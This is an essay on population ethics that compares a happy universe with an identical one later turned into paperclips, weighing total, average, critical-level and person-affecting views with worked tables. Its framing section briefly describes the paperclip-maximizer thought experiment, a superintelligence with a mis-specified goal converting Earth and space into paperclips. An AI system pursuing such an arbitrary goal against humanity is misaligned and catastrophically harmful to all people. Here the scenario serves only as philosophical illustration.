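# Two identical universes, one later turned into paperclips: is it worse than the one that stays happy, and why?

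## The two worlds and the questions to ask about them

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its everyday cases are decisions about having children and policies that change the size of the population. Its most extreme case is extinction, where one of the outcomes has no later people. Philosophers disagree about extinction because it involves both the deaths of existing people and the absence of people who would otherwise have existed, and moral theories treat these very differently.

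The puzzle of the two universes is a simplified case of extinction. Two universes have exactly the same history up to a certain moment, the turning point. After it, life in one universe, the happy world, continues and goes well. Everything in the other, the paperclip world, turns into paperclips or some other matter without minds or value. The paperclip world seems clearly worse, but it is much harder to say why. The possible reasons lead to very different views of how much worse it is and who, if anyone, has lost something.

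### What the comparison holds fixed

Everyone who lived and died before the turning point had exactly the same life in both worlds. Any good or evil in the past therefore cancels out when we compare the worlds, and any difference in value must come from what happens afterwards. If the laws of nature allowed only one future for each past, the two universes could never diverge, so the split must come from chance or from something outside them, though for most purposes it doesn't matter which.

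The conversion is instant and painless, and nobody sees it coming, so there is no terror or grief beforehand. A real extinction would very probably involve immense suffering, and hardly anyone denies that the suffering would be bad. Leaving it out isolates the question philosophers argue about, which is whether extinction is bad apart from the suffering it causes. A reader who pictures a war or a plague is therefore judging a different case.

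After the conversion, nothing remains that feels, wants anything or has value of its own. People, animals, paintings and any creatures on distant planets are all gone, and life does not start again later.

The later lives in the happy world go well according to all three of the main competing theories of welfare, the term philosophers use for how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Hedonists say welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists say it consists of getting what one wants. Objective list theorists say it consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship, which they think benefit a person whether or not that person wants them.

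### An example in numbers

In a small example, 100 people have each lived 80 good years and died before the turning point. Ten more people are alive at the turning point, all aged 40, and all their years so far have been good. In the happy world, those ten each live another 40 good years, and 1,000 people come after them, each living 80 good years. In the paperclip world, nobody lives after the turning point. Each good year counts as one unit of welfare.

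| | Happy world | Paperclip world | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people who died before the turning point | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| The ten people alive at the turning point | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| The 1,000 later people | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Total | 88,800 | 8,400 | 80,400 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from people who never exist in the paperclip world. The ten account for 400 units, about half of one per cent. Someone who gives weight only to the ten and someone who gives weight to everyone can agree that the paperclip world is worse but differ by a factor of about 200 on how much worse.

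The arithmetic is based on the assumptions that a good year is worth the same whoever has it and that years can be added up across different lives. Some philosophers reject the second assumption, but they can still read the table as a record of who has what in each world.

### The paperclip maker and its mind

The paperclips come from the literature on artificial intelligence. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom's point was that a very intelligent machine need not share any human goals. If its programmers made a bad enough mistake about its goals, it might start turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space"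 into paperclip factories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used the same image in a message to a mailing list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented the paper at a conference. Bostrom probably wrote the paper some time before presenting it, so it is still unclear who used the image first. The two also had different mistakes in mind. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers imagine a machine whose makers told it to produce paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said that in the intended story, the makers gave the machine some other goal, but its internal workings produced an arbitrary one instead. This difference matters to engineers, but it hardly affects the puzzle, which uses only the end state. The wiki entry describes the machine's goal as something humans would consider "almost worthless",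 while the puzzle treats it as completely worthless.

A machine capable of turning a universe into paperclips, however, might have a mind. If it does, the paperclip world contains at least one being that gets what it wants on an enormous scale, so something of value may remain.

Contributors to the forum LessWrong debated this in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*. The opening post offers a choice between a disaster that kills all life except a sapient AI that makes paperclips and one that kills the AI too. One contributor pointed out that the machine could do reasonably well on several theories of welfare. It satisfies its desires, and it learns and solves hard problems in science and engineering, which an objective list of goods might include. Whether it feels pleasure or pain would depend on which design is best for producing paperclips. Leaving aside the machine's effects on other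 life, the contributor thought its existence was better than nothing, but far from the best use of the same resources.

Others were unpersuaded. One replied that a machine that had filled all the space it could reach might still want paperclips in places it could not reach, and that if frustrated desires count against a life, this life could be worse than nothing. Another expected the machine to have no inner life at all, and doubted that we can infer anything about it from human experience of satisfaction or learning. Bostrom had also left that question open, qualifying his mention of an artificial intellect's conscious life with "if it has one".

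The exchange doesn't settle whether a paperclip maker would have welfare, and nobody is in a position to, but it does show why the puzzle needs a stipulation. If the machine had a mind, and its satisfaction over millions of years came to 80,400 units, the two totals in the table would be equal. Someone who judged worlds by their totals would then have to call the paperclip world just as good as the happy one. That may be an interesting result about machine minds, but it distracts from the question of what is lost when nothing is left. So in the puzzle, whatever does the converting has no experiences and no desires that count, and it ends up as paperclips too.

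### Four questions about the paperclip world

"Is it worse?" is easy to confuse with three related questions: whether the paperclip world is bad in itself, whether it is worse for anyone, and whether anyone was wronged.

Asking whether the paperclip world is worse means asking how the two worlds rank. On an impersonal view, one world can be better than another without being better for anyone in particular. The best-known impersonal view is the total view, which ranks worlds by their sum of welfare. On that view the happy world is better, with 88,800 units to the paperclip world's 8,400. On a person-affecting view, a world is worse only if it is worse for someone whose interests count. The interests of the ten people alive at the turning point count on any version of this view. The 1,000 later people are what philosophers call merely possible people, who exist in one of the worlds being compared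 but not in the other. If their interests count, a person-affecting view may reach nearly the same verdict as the total view. Otherwise, the only loss that counts is the 400 units of welfare that the ten people lose.

We can ask whether the paperclip world is bad in itself, without comparing it with the happy world. The shared past then no longer cancels out. The paperclip world contains 8,400 good years and no bad ones, after which nothing good or bad happens to anybody. Judged by its contents, it is a good world in which life ended early, and it is better than a universe in which nobody ever lived. People who call it terrible usually mean that it is terrible compared with what could have been. People can also make the opposite mistake of calling a world good because it is better than another, even though both are full of misery.

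Three groups of people could be worse off in the paperclip world. The 100 who died before the turning point had identical lives in both worlds, so only something that happens after their deaths could be worse for them. The ten lose 40 good years each. On the deprivation account, death is bad for a person because of the good life it takes away, so the ten are clearly worse off. A follower of the ancient philosopher Epicurus would disagree even about them, arguing that once death has come there is no longer anyone for it to be bad for. The 1,000 are a harder case because they never exist in the paperclip world, and it is not obvious that people who never exist can be worse off.

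If a chance event turned everything into paperclips, it might be the worst thing that could happen, but nobody would be to blame and nobody would have been wronged. Someone could have a complaint if one of the ten pressed a button at the turning point, knowing what it does. In a 2017 paper (abstract reproduced in a 2023 blog post, *Extinction*), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns listed four reasons for thinking human extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or death, and involve various psychological traumas. Finneron-Burns judged these reasons by contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong, roughly, if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. By that standard, only the pain, death and trauma of existing people count as reasons. The puzzle stipulates that there is no pain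 or trauma, which leaves the early deaths of the other nine. Those deaths would be just as wrong if a thousand strangers lived on elsewhere.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek identify the assumption behind this conclusion and object to it. Finneron-Burns and another philosopher, Johann Frick, both assume that merely possible people cannot be harmed by not existing and therefore have no claim to be brought into existence. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, the number of possible complainants grows from nine to 1,009, and the answer to "was anyone wronged?" depends on the answer to "was it worse for anyone?"

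### Going extinct and being extinct

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about extinction, has sorted the positions in this debate into three families. *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) summarizes them for medical readers. The scheme is based on the distinction between going extinct, which is a process, and being extinct, the condition that follows. In the puzzle, going extinct takes an instant, and the ten lose their remaining years. Being extinct is everything after that, including the absence of the 1,000.

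Kellis and Torres introduce the families with a thought experiment. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion. A catastrophe kills exactly 10 billion in each, leaving a billion survivors in A and none in B. They ask whether the scenario in B is worse and, separately, whether a person who caused both catastrophes would have done something "extra" wrong in B.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad or wrong only insofar as going extinct is. Ten billion people die in each world, so the two catastrophes are equally bad and the culprit in B did nothing more wrong. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because it prevents future people from existing and rules out whatever else would have been good about the future, such as scientific discoveries, so the catastrophe in B is much worse. Pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct would be better than carrying on, so they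 consider the catastrophe in B the better of the two, although most of them support only voluntary extinction.

The thought experiment has the great merit of keeping the number of deaths equal, but World A starts with a billion more people than World B. It therefore compares two catastrophes and doesn't help much in comparing the value of the two worlds as wholes. The two universes avoid this problem because they have the same past, but they differ in two ways at once, since the paperclip universe has both the ten early deaths and the 1,000 missing lives.

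A small change to the example separates the two views. Suppose the conversion never happens and the ten live to 80, but all freely decide not to have children. The total is 8,800, still 80,000 short of the happy world. An equivalence theorist finds nothing bad in this, since nobody died early or was forced into anything. A further-loss theorist who counts future welfare still finds almost all of the original loss. Kellis and Torres quote the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

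On an equivalence view, the paperclip world involves a loss of at most 400 units, and none if the equivalence theorist agrees with Epicurus about death. Further-loss theorists add some or all of the 80,000, and perhaps goods that the table leaves out. Pro-extinctionism is harder to apply to this case. The reasons Kellis and Torres give for it are human damage to the environment and the amount of human suffering, but the conversion destroys the environment along with the people, and life in the happy world goes well. A pro-extinctionist who still prefers the paperclip world needs a stronger premise, such as that no amount of happiness can make up for the suffering that even good lives contain.

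Torres's families do not exactly match the division between impersonal and person-affecting views. Kellis and Torres say that equivalence views follow from person-affecting theories, on which an event is good or bad only if it affects an actual, existing person. This is true of the theories they describe, but someone who thinks that never existing can be worse for the person who never exists could accept a person-affecting view and still count the 1,000 as a further loss.

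Kellis and Torres's own verdict shows why it matters to distinguish "worse" from "bad in itself". They think a long future for humanity would be good, provided the lives in it are worth living, and they are not convinced that being extinct would itself be bad or wrong. Both claims can be true, because an empty universe may be neither good nor bad. But if the long future is good and the empty one is neutral, it is natural to conclude that the empty one is worse, which is the further-loss verdict. An equivalence theorist who rejects this conclusion has to explain how a future can be good without its absence making things worse.

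### Alternatives, or two real universes

The phrase "two universes" has two readings. On the first, there is only one universe, and the happy world and the paperclip world are the two ways it could go from the turning point. The same ten people are alive at that point in both worlds, so it makes sense to say that each of them would have had 40 more years. The happy world is the counterfactual baseline for measuring the loss. Most of population ethics concerns comparisons of this kind. "The happy world" and "the paperclip world" are names for alternatives unless both universes are explicitly described as real.

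On the second reading, both universes exist, far apart or completely cut off from each other, and only one turns into paperclips. Twenty people are then alive at the turning point. Each of the ten who die has an exact double who lives to 80, but those later years belong to the double, so they are not years the dead person has lost. What the ten have lost depends on what would have happened to them without the conversion, and we cannot tell that from the happy universe. Their universe might have gone exactly as its twin did, or an asteroid might equally have been due the next morning. The second reading also raises the question, which cannot come up on the first, of whether the destruction of one universe is any less bad because a happy copy of its people carries on elsewhere.

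## The view that every missing happy life counts

If the two worlds are alternatives, the total view counts the whole gap of 80,400 good years against the paperclip world, including the years of people who never exist there. The rival impersonal views change only a term or two in the total view's formula, but those changes can reverse its conclusion.

### The total view and the shared past

Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, surveyed what the main theories of value imply about human survival and wrote several of them out as formulas. Let N be the number of people who ever live in a world, and w₁, w₂ and so on their lifetime welfare. On the total view:

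Value of a world = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

Because this is a sum, we can split it at the turning point. If P is the welfare before that point and H is the welfare after it in the happy world, the happy world's total is P + H. The paperclip world has no welfare after it, so its total is P, and the difference between the two is H. In the example, P is 8,400 and H is 80,400. If a historian discovered that the hundred had been miserable, P would fall in both worlds and H would stay the same.

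The sum also gives every additional good life the same weight, however many people there are already. The thousandth later person adds 80 units, as the first did.

One argument for counting people who might never exist compares outcomes that have nobody in common. In a discussion under the Oxford Uehiro Centre's post *How Important Is Population Ethics?*, the post's author imagines an empty world to which we must add either one person with a life barely worth living or 10 billion other people with extremely good lives. Adding the 10 billion seems clearly better, but we cannot explain this by saying that someone fares better in that outcome than in the other, because nobody exists in both.

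Karnofsky gives another argument in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, a dialogue between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian version of himself. World A has 5 billion people whose lives rate 8 out of 10. World B has 5 billion people at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7. World C has 10 billion people at 8. B seems better than A, because half its people are better off than anyone in A and the rest still have good lives. C seems better than B, because half the people lose a tenth of a point while the other half gain a whole point. It follows that C is better than A, although the only difference is that C has twice as many people. The weak point is the step from A to B, which assumes that adding people with good lives doesn't make a world worse. Karnofsky's non-utilitarian considers denying this, but the utilitarian replies that if extra people make things worse, extinction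 would be wonderful.

Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, reaches a similar position by elimination. Apart from any suffering or loss among the living, extinction is bad only because history then contains less welfare than it could have. The paper argues that extinction is not bad in itself, since it would be better than a million years of lives not worth living, and that it doesn't harm potential people, because they do not exist. For the claim about lost welfare, Da Silva draws on Jeff McMahan's idea of a noncomparative benefit, which is good for a person even though its absence would not have been worse for them.

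If the loss is only a quantity, however, a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for it. Da Silva concludes that imminent extinction could be the better outcome if it brought enormous benefits to people now alive. In the example, the ten people would need 80,400 extra units in total, which is about a hundred full lifetimes' worth of welfare each. Anyone who finds that trade unacceptable has a reason to doubt that adding up welfare captures everything that matters.

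### Sidgwick and Parfit

Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) defines right conduct as whatever produces "the greatest amount of happiness on the whole", a definition John Q (2026) quotes in *Utilitarianism*. Sidgwick's remark that a universal refusal to have children would be a crime follows from this definition. The full sentence, as Quotewise reproduces it, includes the qualification "from a Utilitarian point of view". The refusal kills nobody, so the crime must lie in the missing happiness. The remark comes from a discussion of celibacy, which Sidgwick thought permissible for an individual because plenty of other people would keep the population up.

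Sidgwick also saw that maximizing total happiness could mean letting the population grow past the point where average happiness is highest. John Q, a critic of pro-natalism, thinks utilitarianism went wrong with Sidgwick and contrasts Sidgwick's version with the older idea of utilitarianism as a public philosophy.

The best-known argument applying the total view to extinction is at the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He predicted that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Psychologists have since tested this prediction. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilization began only a few thousand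 years ago. If that possible history were a day, civilization so far would have taken up a fraction of a second.

Parfit's argument assumes that the population recovers after the smaller war, which is reasonable but not certain. A steady population of 8 billion would live 8 × 10¹⁸ years in total over a billion years. If the 1% who survive the smaller war bring the population back to 8 billion within a thousand years, that war removes at most 8 × 10¹² years of life, and the step from there to extinction removes about a million times more. But if the population stays at 1% of its old size for good, the smaller war removes 99% of the future years of life, and extinction removes only the remaining 1%. On the total view, the greater difference would then be between peace and the smaller war.

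Parfit expected agreement from utilitarians, who care about the lost happiness, and from people who care more about future achievements in science, art and justice. The second group's reasons go beyond welfare. *Why prevent human extinction? (2024)* argues against counting a separate value for humanity itself on top of the welfare of future lives.

### How many people the future could hold

If humanity stays on Earth for another billion years, with a constant population of 8 billion and lifespans of 80 years, 10¹⁷ (100 quadrillion) people will live. A billion years is roughly the time available, since Mogensen cites a projection that multicellular life on Earth will end in 0.8 to 1.2 billion years. Karnofsky cites an Our World in Data figure of 625 quadrillion people who could ever be born, and an estimate by Bostrom of well over 10⁴⁶, which includes digital people (minds that run on computers).

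In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates the expected number of future lives at about 10³⁰. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Most of Newberry's 10³⁰ comes from scenarios in which humanity lasts for millions or billions of years, spreads to other stars and galaxies, and consists mainly of digital people. Newberry thinks that even someone extremely pessimistic about such scenarios should expect about 10²⁸ lives.

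An expected number is an average weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of 10³² lives is enough for an expected 10³⁰, even if the future is 99% likely to be short. The unit is a "human-life-equivalent", and a digital person's existence may or may not contain as much welfare as a human life. According to Da Silva, John Broome finds it plausible that the absence of future people would be bad but thinks we have no idea how bad, partly because we don't know how well those people would have lived.

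Even on the Earth-bound figure, there would be more than 12 million future lives for every person now alive, compared with a hundred for each of the ten people in the example. With realistic numbers, someone who holds the total view can almost ignore the deaths when measuring how much worse extinction is, which many people find hard to accept.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's post shows how this view could affect a decision. We can either save 100 million people from malaria with near certainty or remove a 1% chance of a bioterrorist attack that would kill all 7 billion people then alive. The attack's expected death toll is 70 million, so someone who counts only existing people should choose the malaria programme. Someone who also counts future generations should prevent the attack. Karnofsky is partly persuaded by this reasoning. If arguments like this were the only ones for reducing the risk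 of existential catastrophe, he would spend a chunk of a billion dollars on that goal, but probably not most of the money.

On the total view, survival is better only if future lives are good on balance, and Mogensen points out that animal lives count too. Human civilization has displaced many wild animals. If their lives are worth living, human extinction might allow a much larger animal population to flourish, and on the total view that gain could outweigh the human loss. There is no such gain in the paperclip universe, because the animals are turned into paperclips too.

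### Other ways of combining welfare

On the average view, the better world is the one with the higher welfare per person:

Value of a world = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) ÷ N

The happy world has 88,800 units and 1,110 people, an average of 80. The paperclip world has 8,400 units and 110 people, an average of about 76.4. The happy world's average is higher only because ten people in the paperclip world die early; the 1,000 later people contribute nothing to the difference. If those ten had lived to 80 without having children, the average would also have been 80, so Sidgwick's universal refusal would be no loss by this measure.

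If the 1,000 later people live only 70 good years each, the happy world's average drops to about 71, so the paperclip world ranks higher. The two worlds tie when the later people live just under 76 years each. If their lives are shorter than that, the average view implies that it would be better to kill the ten and prevent a thousand long and happy lives.

This happens because the shared past no longer cancels out. If the later lives still last 70 years, but the hundred people who died earlier had only 40 good years each instead of 80, the averages become about 67 for the happy world and 40 for the paperclip world. The happy world is then better again, although nothing after the turning point has changed. Parfit objected that, on this view, a high quality of life in ancient Egypt would make it more likely that having a child now is bad, although research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to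 that decision.

We could leave out the dead and average only over those alive at or after the turning point. In the version with 70-year lives, the average is then about 70 in the happy world and 40 in the other. But Parfit also had a reply to this. In his example, the French are slightly better off than everyone else, and a disease makes nearly everyone except the French sterile. The remaining French end up a little worse off than they would otherwise have been, but the average rises because billions of people with good but less excellent lives never exist. It is hard to believe this would be an improvement.

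Variable-value views are a compromise that multiplies average welfare by a function of population size. The function rises quickly at first and then levels off, so extra people matter a lot in a small population and hardly at all in a huge one. Mogensen reports Tarsney and Thomas's result that when the background population (everyone whose existence and welfare are the same in both outcomes) is large enough, a new life counts as an improvement on average and variable-value views roughly when its welfare exceeds the background average. Suppose a million people, instead of a hundred, had lived 80 good years before the turning point. On the average view, the later people would then need about 79.6 good years each for the happy world to be better.

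The background population includes every creature with moral standing, anywhere in the universe. If most wild animals have had miserable lives, the background average may be negative, and adding people with bad lives could count as an improvement if their lives were slightly less bad than that average. So someone who applies the average view to extinction needs to know how happy animals, and possibly aliens, are. I think this is a strong reason to reject the average view, since how distant strangers fare doesn't seem to bear on whether a good life is worth adding.

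The critical-level view avoids that problem by subtracting a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare:

Value of a world = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (w_N − c)

The level at which adding a person makes a world neither better nor worse is c. If c is zero, this is the total view. The past cancels again because the formula is still a sum. The ten exist in both worlds, so their loss is 400 whatever c is, while each later person adds 80 − c to the happy world. The happy world is better by 10,400 if c is 70 and worse by 9,600 if c is 90. If c is 80, the later people add nothing, and the only difference is the 400 units lost by the ten.

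| View | Happy world, later people live 80 years | Happy world, later people live 70 years | Paperclip world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 88,800 | 78,800 | 8,400 |
| Average | 80 | about 71 | about 76.4 |
| Critical level of 70 | 11,100 | 1,100 | 700 |
| Critical level of 90 | −11,100 | −21,100 | −1,500 |

If the critical level c is above zero, the critical-level view can rank adding people in torment above adding people with good lives. With c at 90 good years, adding a thousand people at 80 lowers the total by 10,000, while adding ten people in torment, at −100 each, lowers it by only 1,900. Nobody would seriously set c that high, since almost every human life so far would then have made the world worse. A lower c makes such cases rarer, but they still arise for lives between zero and c if there are enough of them.

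Mogensen also argues that a critical level high enough to exclude human lives barely worth living probably excludes most animals' lives too, so the world would be better without nearly all animals. Some defenders propose a lower level for simpler creatures. But if that level is zero for ants, enough barely contented ants would be better than any population of flourishing humans. Mogensen discusses Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy run largely by short-lived copies of digital minds, some lasting only minutes. If such copies made up most of the estimated 10³⁰ future lives, that future would be a catastrophe on the critical-level view.

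On some views, the distribution of welfare also matters. Prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. As a result, a bad life counts against a world more than an equally good life counts for it, so prioritarians are more pessimistic about the actual future than followers of the total view. In the puzzle, where nobody's later life is bad, they still prefer the happy world.

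For egalitarians, much depends on how they measure inequality. If everyone in the happy world lives to 80, that world has no inequality, while in the paperclip world the ten live 40 years less than the hundred. If the later people live to 70 instead, adding up the gaps between every pair of people gives 1,100,000 years for the happy world and 40,000 for the paperclip world. The Gini coefficient, which adjusts for population size and average welfare, reverses the order. It is about 0.013 for the happy world and 0.043 for the paperclip world. Most egalitarians care about welfare as well as equality, so neither measure would settle their overall verdict.

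### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit's most famous objection to the total view is the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view implies that for any population of at least 10 billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. In the example, replacing the 1,000 later people with 80,001 people who each have one unit of welfare would make the total one unit higher than in the happy world, so the total view would rank the result as better.

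Karnofsky's non-utilitarian raises a harsher version, in which the 1,000 later people are as miserable as they would have been happy, at −80 each, and there are 160,001 additional people at one unit each. The later lives sum to 80,001, compared with 80,000 in the happy world, so on this view it is also better than the happy world.

Neither case gives us a reason to prefer the paperclips. The happy world doesn't sacrifice quality for numbers, since the later people live just as well as the earlier ones. Someone can reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still think the happy world is far better. The objection casts doubt on the claim that it is better because its total happiness is greater, and on the exact figure of 80,400. According to a Queen's University summary, the philosopher Owen Clifton raises a related objection that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, so the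 total does not explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible and losing a dystopian one would not.

One reply is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Karnofsky's utilitarian suggests that we recoil from it because we can't grasp how enormous the larger population would have to be. The online text *Population Ethics* adds that almost everyone accepts some trade-off between quality and numbers, since a world of 8 billion people is surely better than a world with one slightly happier person. That is true, but it doesn't show that the trade-off has no limit. A stronger defence is Gustaf Arrhenius's proof, which the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes, that anyone who denies the Repugnant Conclusion must give up at least one other claim that seems very hard to deny. If every option has an unwelcome consequence, the Repugnant Conclusion counts less against the total view than it first appears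 to.

Parfit explored putting an upper limit on the value of extra happiness within any one period. Suffering can't have a similar limit, because one more person in agony is always just as bad. He then considered a huge and flourishing population in which one person in every 10 billion has a life not worth living. If all the people live in the same century, the value of their happiness reaches its limit while the badness of the suffering keeps growing, so the outcome is very bad. If the same people are spread over many centuries, the outcome is very good. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion and could not believe it.

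A third reply keeps the sum but changes what is added. Mogensen describes work by Teruji Thomas and Jacob Nebel in which a person's welfare is a pair of numbers, one for higher goods and one for lower pleasures. Each kind is totalled separately, and the total for lower pleasures matters only when populations tie on higher goods. A population at (100, 0) is then better than any number of people at (0, 1), and the Repugnant Conclusion no longer follows. The happy world is still clearly better as long as its later people enjoy some of the higher goods. In the simplest version, however, any amount of a higher good, however small, outweighs any quantity of ordinary pleasure, which is also hard to believe. Nebel has proposed a modified ordering to avoid some of the objections.

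### Whether it matters when a species ends

In *On becoming extinct*, James Lenman (2002) gives a different argument against the impersonal case. Humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, and Lenman argues that, from an impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter when. We may care about having successors, much as people want children, but we care as members of a particular generation. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds the impersonal part of the argument convincing. Cholbi extends to Lenman a criticism of Samuel Scheffler, who also writes about our stake in future generations, and traces the disagreement with Scheffler to deeper questions about time and value.

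A follower of the total view can agree that dates don't matter in themselves. If all of human history had happened a million years later, with the same lives in it, the sum would be the same. This is also why Parfit found the Absurd Conclusion so hard to accept. But besides ending later, the happy world contains 1,000 more lives and 400 more years for the ten, and these still count when we look at all of history at once.

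So Lenman also needs the premise that additional good lives do not make a history better. This has some plausibility, since we can be glad that tigers exist without thinking that every extra tiger improves the world, and perhaps we should think of humanity in the same way. The comparison seems weaker for individual people. Everyone dies eventually, but it still matters whether the ten die at 40 or at 80. A critic of the total view can answer that it matters because the earlier death is worse for someone, and that this is not true of the 1,000.

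## The view that only people who exist anyway lose anything

Someone who rejects the total view can hold that the paperclip world is worse only because ten people die at 40. In the example, the difference between the two worlds is then 400 units instead of 80,400. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave this way of thinking its slogan in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

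Neutrality can be a claim about obligation or about value. Elliott Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) treats it as a claim about obligation, namely that we may create people who would have good lives but don't have to, other things being equal. The happy world could still be better by the full 80,400, since morality may not always require us to bring about the best outcome. Neutrality gives the answer 400 only if it is a claim about value, meaning that the 1,000 later people don't make the happy world better.

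### Why the missing people might not count

Many defenders of this view start from two claims, which Thornley sets out in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. The first is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for some person. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. The usual argument for the second claim is that if existing were better for one of the 1,000, never existing would have to be worse for that person, but that person does not exist in the paperclip world, so nothing there can be worse for them. Melinda Roberts rejects the second claim but reaches a similar answer by denying that the loss from never existing matters morally.

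The two claims are most powerful when nobody dies early. If the ten live to 80, just as happily, but have no children, the happy world is better for nobody, so the two claims imply that it isn't better. If the ten die at 40, the happy world is better for ten people, but the two claims don't determine how much better it is. To get the figure of 400, we must also assume that the difference in value between two worlds is the sum of what people gain and lose.

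The objection underlying the formal argument is that the total view treats people as containers for welfare. On the person-affecting view, happiness matters because people matter, so nothing is lost when a possible person never exists.

This view also protects the living from extreme demands. In *Topics in Population Ethics*, Thomas (2016) imagines that the Earth will vaporise next year, killing everyone painlessly. We can prevent this and secure another thousand generations, but only if everyone now alive endures suffering slightly worse for them than a painless death. The same choice would arise in our example if the ten could stop the conversion, but only by living their remaining 40 years in such pain that those years came to −1 unit in total for each of them. On the total view, the ten should accept this, because the 80,000 units in the lives of the 1,000 outweigh their loss of 10. Someone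 who is neutral about the 1,000 would let the conversion happen.

Thornley gives a version with realistic numbers, in which 8 billion people are alive and the future could hold 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. If we maximize expected total welfare, all of us should give up nearly everything good in our lives for a very small increase in the chance of that future. Dividing 8 billion by 10¹⁷ gives about 8 in 100 million. (Thornley's figure is 8 in 10 million, apparently a slipped decimal place.)

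The same neutrality is much less attractive when humanity's survival requires only a trivial harm. Suppose the present generation will live wonderful lives whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person puts up with a scratched finger. On what Thornley calls hard views, creating good lives never justifies harming people who exist anyway, so the scratch would be wrong. Soft views permit the scratch but don't require it. Both answers are hard to believe, and a defender who wants to avoid them has to find some other reason for wanting humanity to continue.

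Another difficulty is that if the later people's welfare never counts, their suffering doesn't count either. Most defenders therefore accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no reason, for their own sake, to create happy ones. Suppose ten of the 1,000 would have terrible lives, at −50 each. If the 990 good lives cannot make up for them, continuing adds 400 for the ten people now alive and subtracts 500 for the ten miserable lives, so the paperclip world is preferable. Thornley calls views that rule out such compensation "very hard". Hard views avoid the result by letting happy new lives cancel out miserable ones.

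### Three ways of deciding who counts

Defenders also disagree about who "exists anyway". Presentists count people who are alive at the time of the choice. Necessitarians count people who will exist whichever option we choose. Actualists count everyone who ever exists in the actual world.

In the base case, presentists and necessitarians both count only the ten and put the loss at 400 units. To separate the two views, suppose that one of the ten can secretly set a timer today that will turn everything into paperclips in a hundred years. The two histories are identical until then, and the ten die at 80 either way. By the time of the conversion, 20 of the 1,000 later people have lived to 80, and another 20 are alive and lose an average of 40 years each. The remaining 960 never exist. The total loss is 77,600 units, including 800 for the 20 who die early.

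| Who counts | Loss in the base case | Loss with the timer |
|---|---|---|
| People alive at the time of the choice | 400 | 0 |
| People who exist in both worlds | 400 | 800 |
| Actual people, if the paperclip world is actual | 400 | 800 |
| Actual people, if the happy world is actual | 80,400 | 77,600 |

Presentists see no loss in the timer case, because everyone the timer will kill is still unborn. If setting it gave one of the ten a moment's pleasure, presentists would have to count that in its favour. But once the 20 are alive, presentists will see a loss of 800 and want to stop the timer, although they have learned nothing new. Thomas rejects presentism because of this inconsistency over time.

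Actualists avoid that problem, but their answer depends on which world is actual. If the paperclip world is actual, the 1,000 people in the base case are merely possible and the loss is 400 units. If the happy world is actual, those 1,000 people are actual too, so their 80,000 units also count (treating never existing as zero). Two actualists, one living in each world, could agree on every fact about both worlds and their estimates of the loss would still differ by a factor of about 200.

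The ranking can also change depending on what the ten choose. Suppose again that they can stop the conversion only by making their remaining years worth −1 unit each. If they refuse, the only actual people are those who lived before the conversion, and the ten are better off by 10 units in total, so they were right to refuse. If they accept, the 1,000 become actual, and their 80,000 units far outweigh the 10, so the ten were right to accept. Whichever option they choose turns out to be right, so the view doesn't help them decide. If the successors would instead be miserable and creating them would slightly benefit the ten, whichever option the ten chose would turn out to be wrong. Some actualists have developed more complex theories to handle such cases, including the one in Jack Spencer's "Stable Actualism".

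Under the plainest necessitarian rule, which Thomas calls simple necessitarianism, we prefer the outcome with the higher total welfare for the people who exist in both outcomes. The rule gives 400 in the base case and 800 with the timer, regardless of when we ask or which world is actual. Of the three rules, it best fits the view that only people who exist anyway can lose anything.

### How much the ten lose

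On the deprivation account, we subtract the welfare in the life a person has from the welfare in the life that person would otherwise have had:

Loss to the ten = 10 × (80 − 40) = 400

Epicurus would put this loss at zero, but the deprivation account has a problem even for people who think death is bad. A person-affecting view counts no loss if one of the 1,000 never exists, but a loss of almost 80 units if the same person exists for one minute before the conversion, twice the loss for a 40-year-old. One minute of infancy doesn't seem important enough to make that difference.

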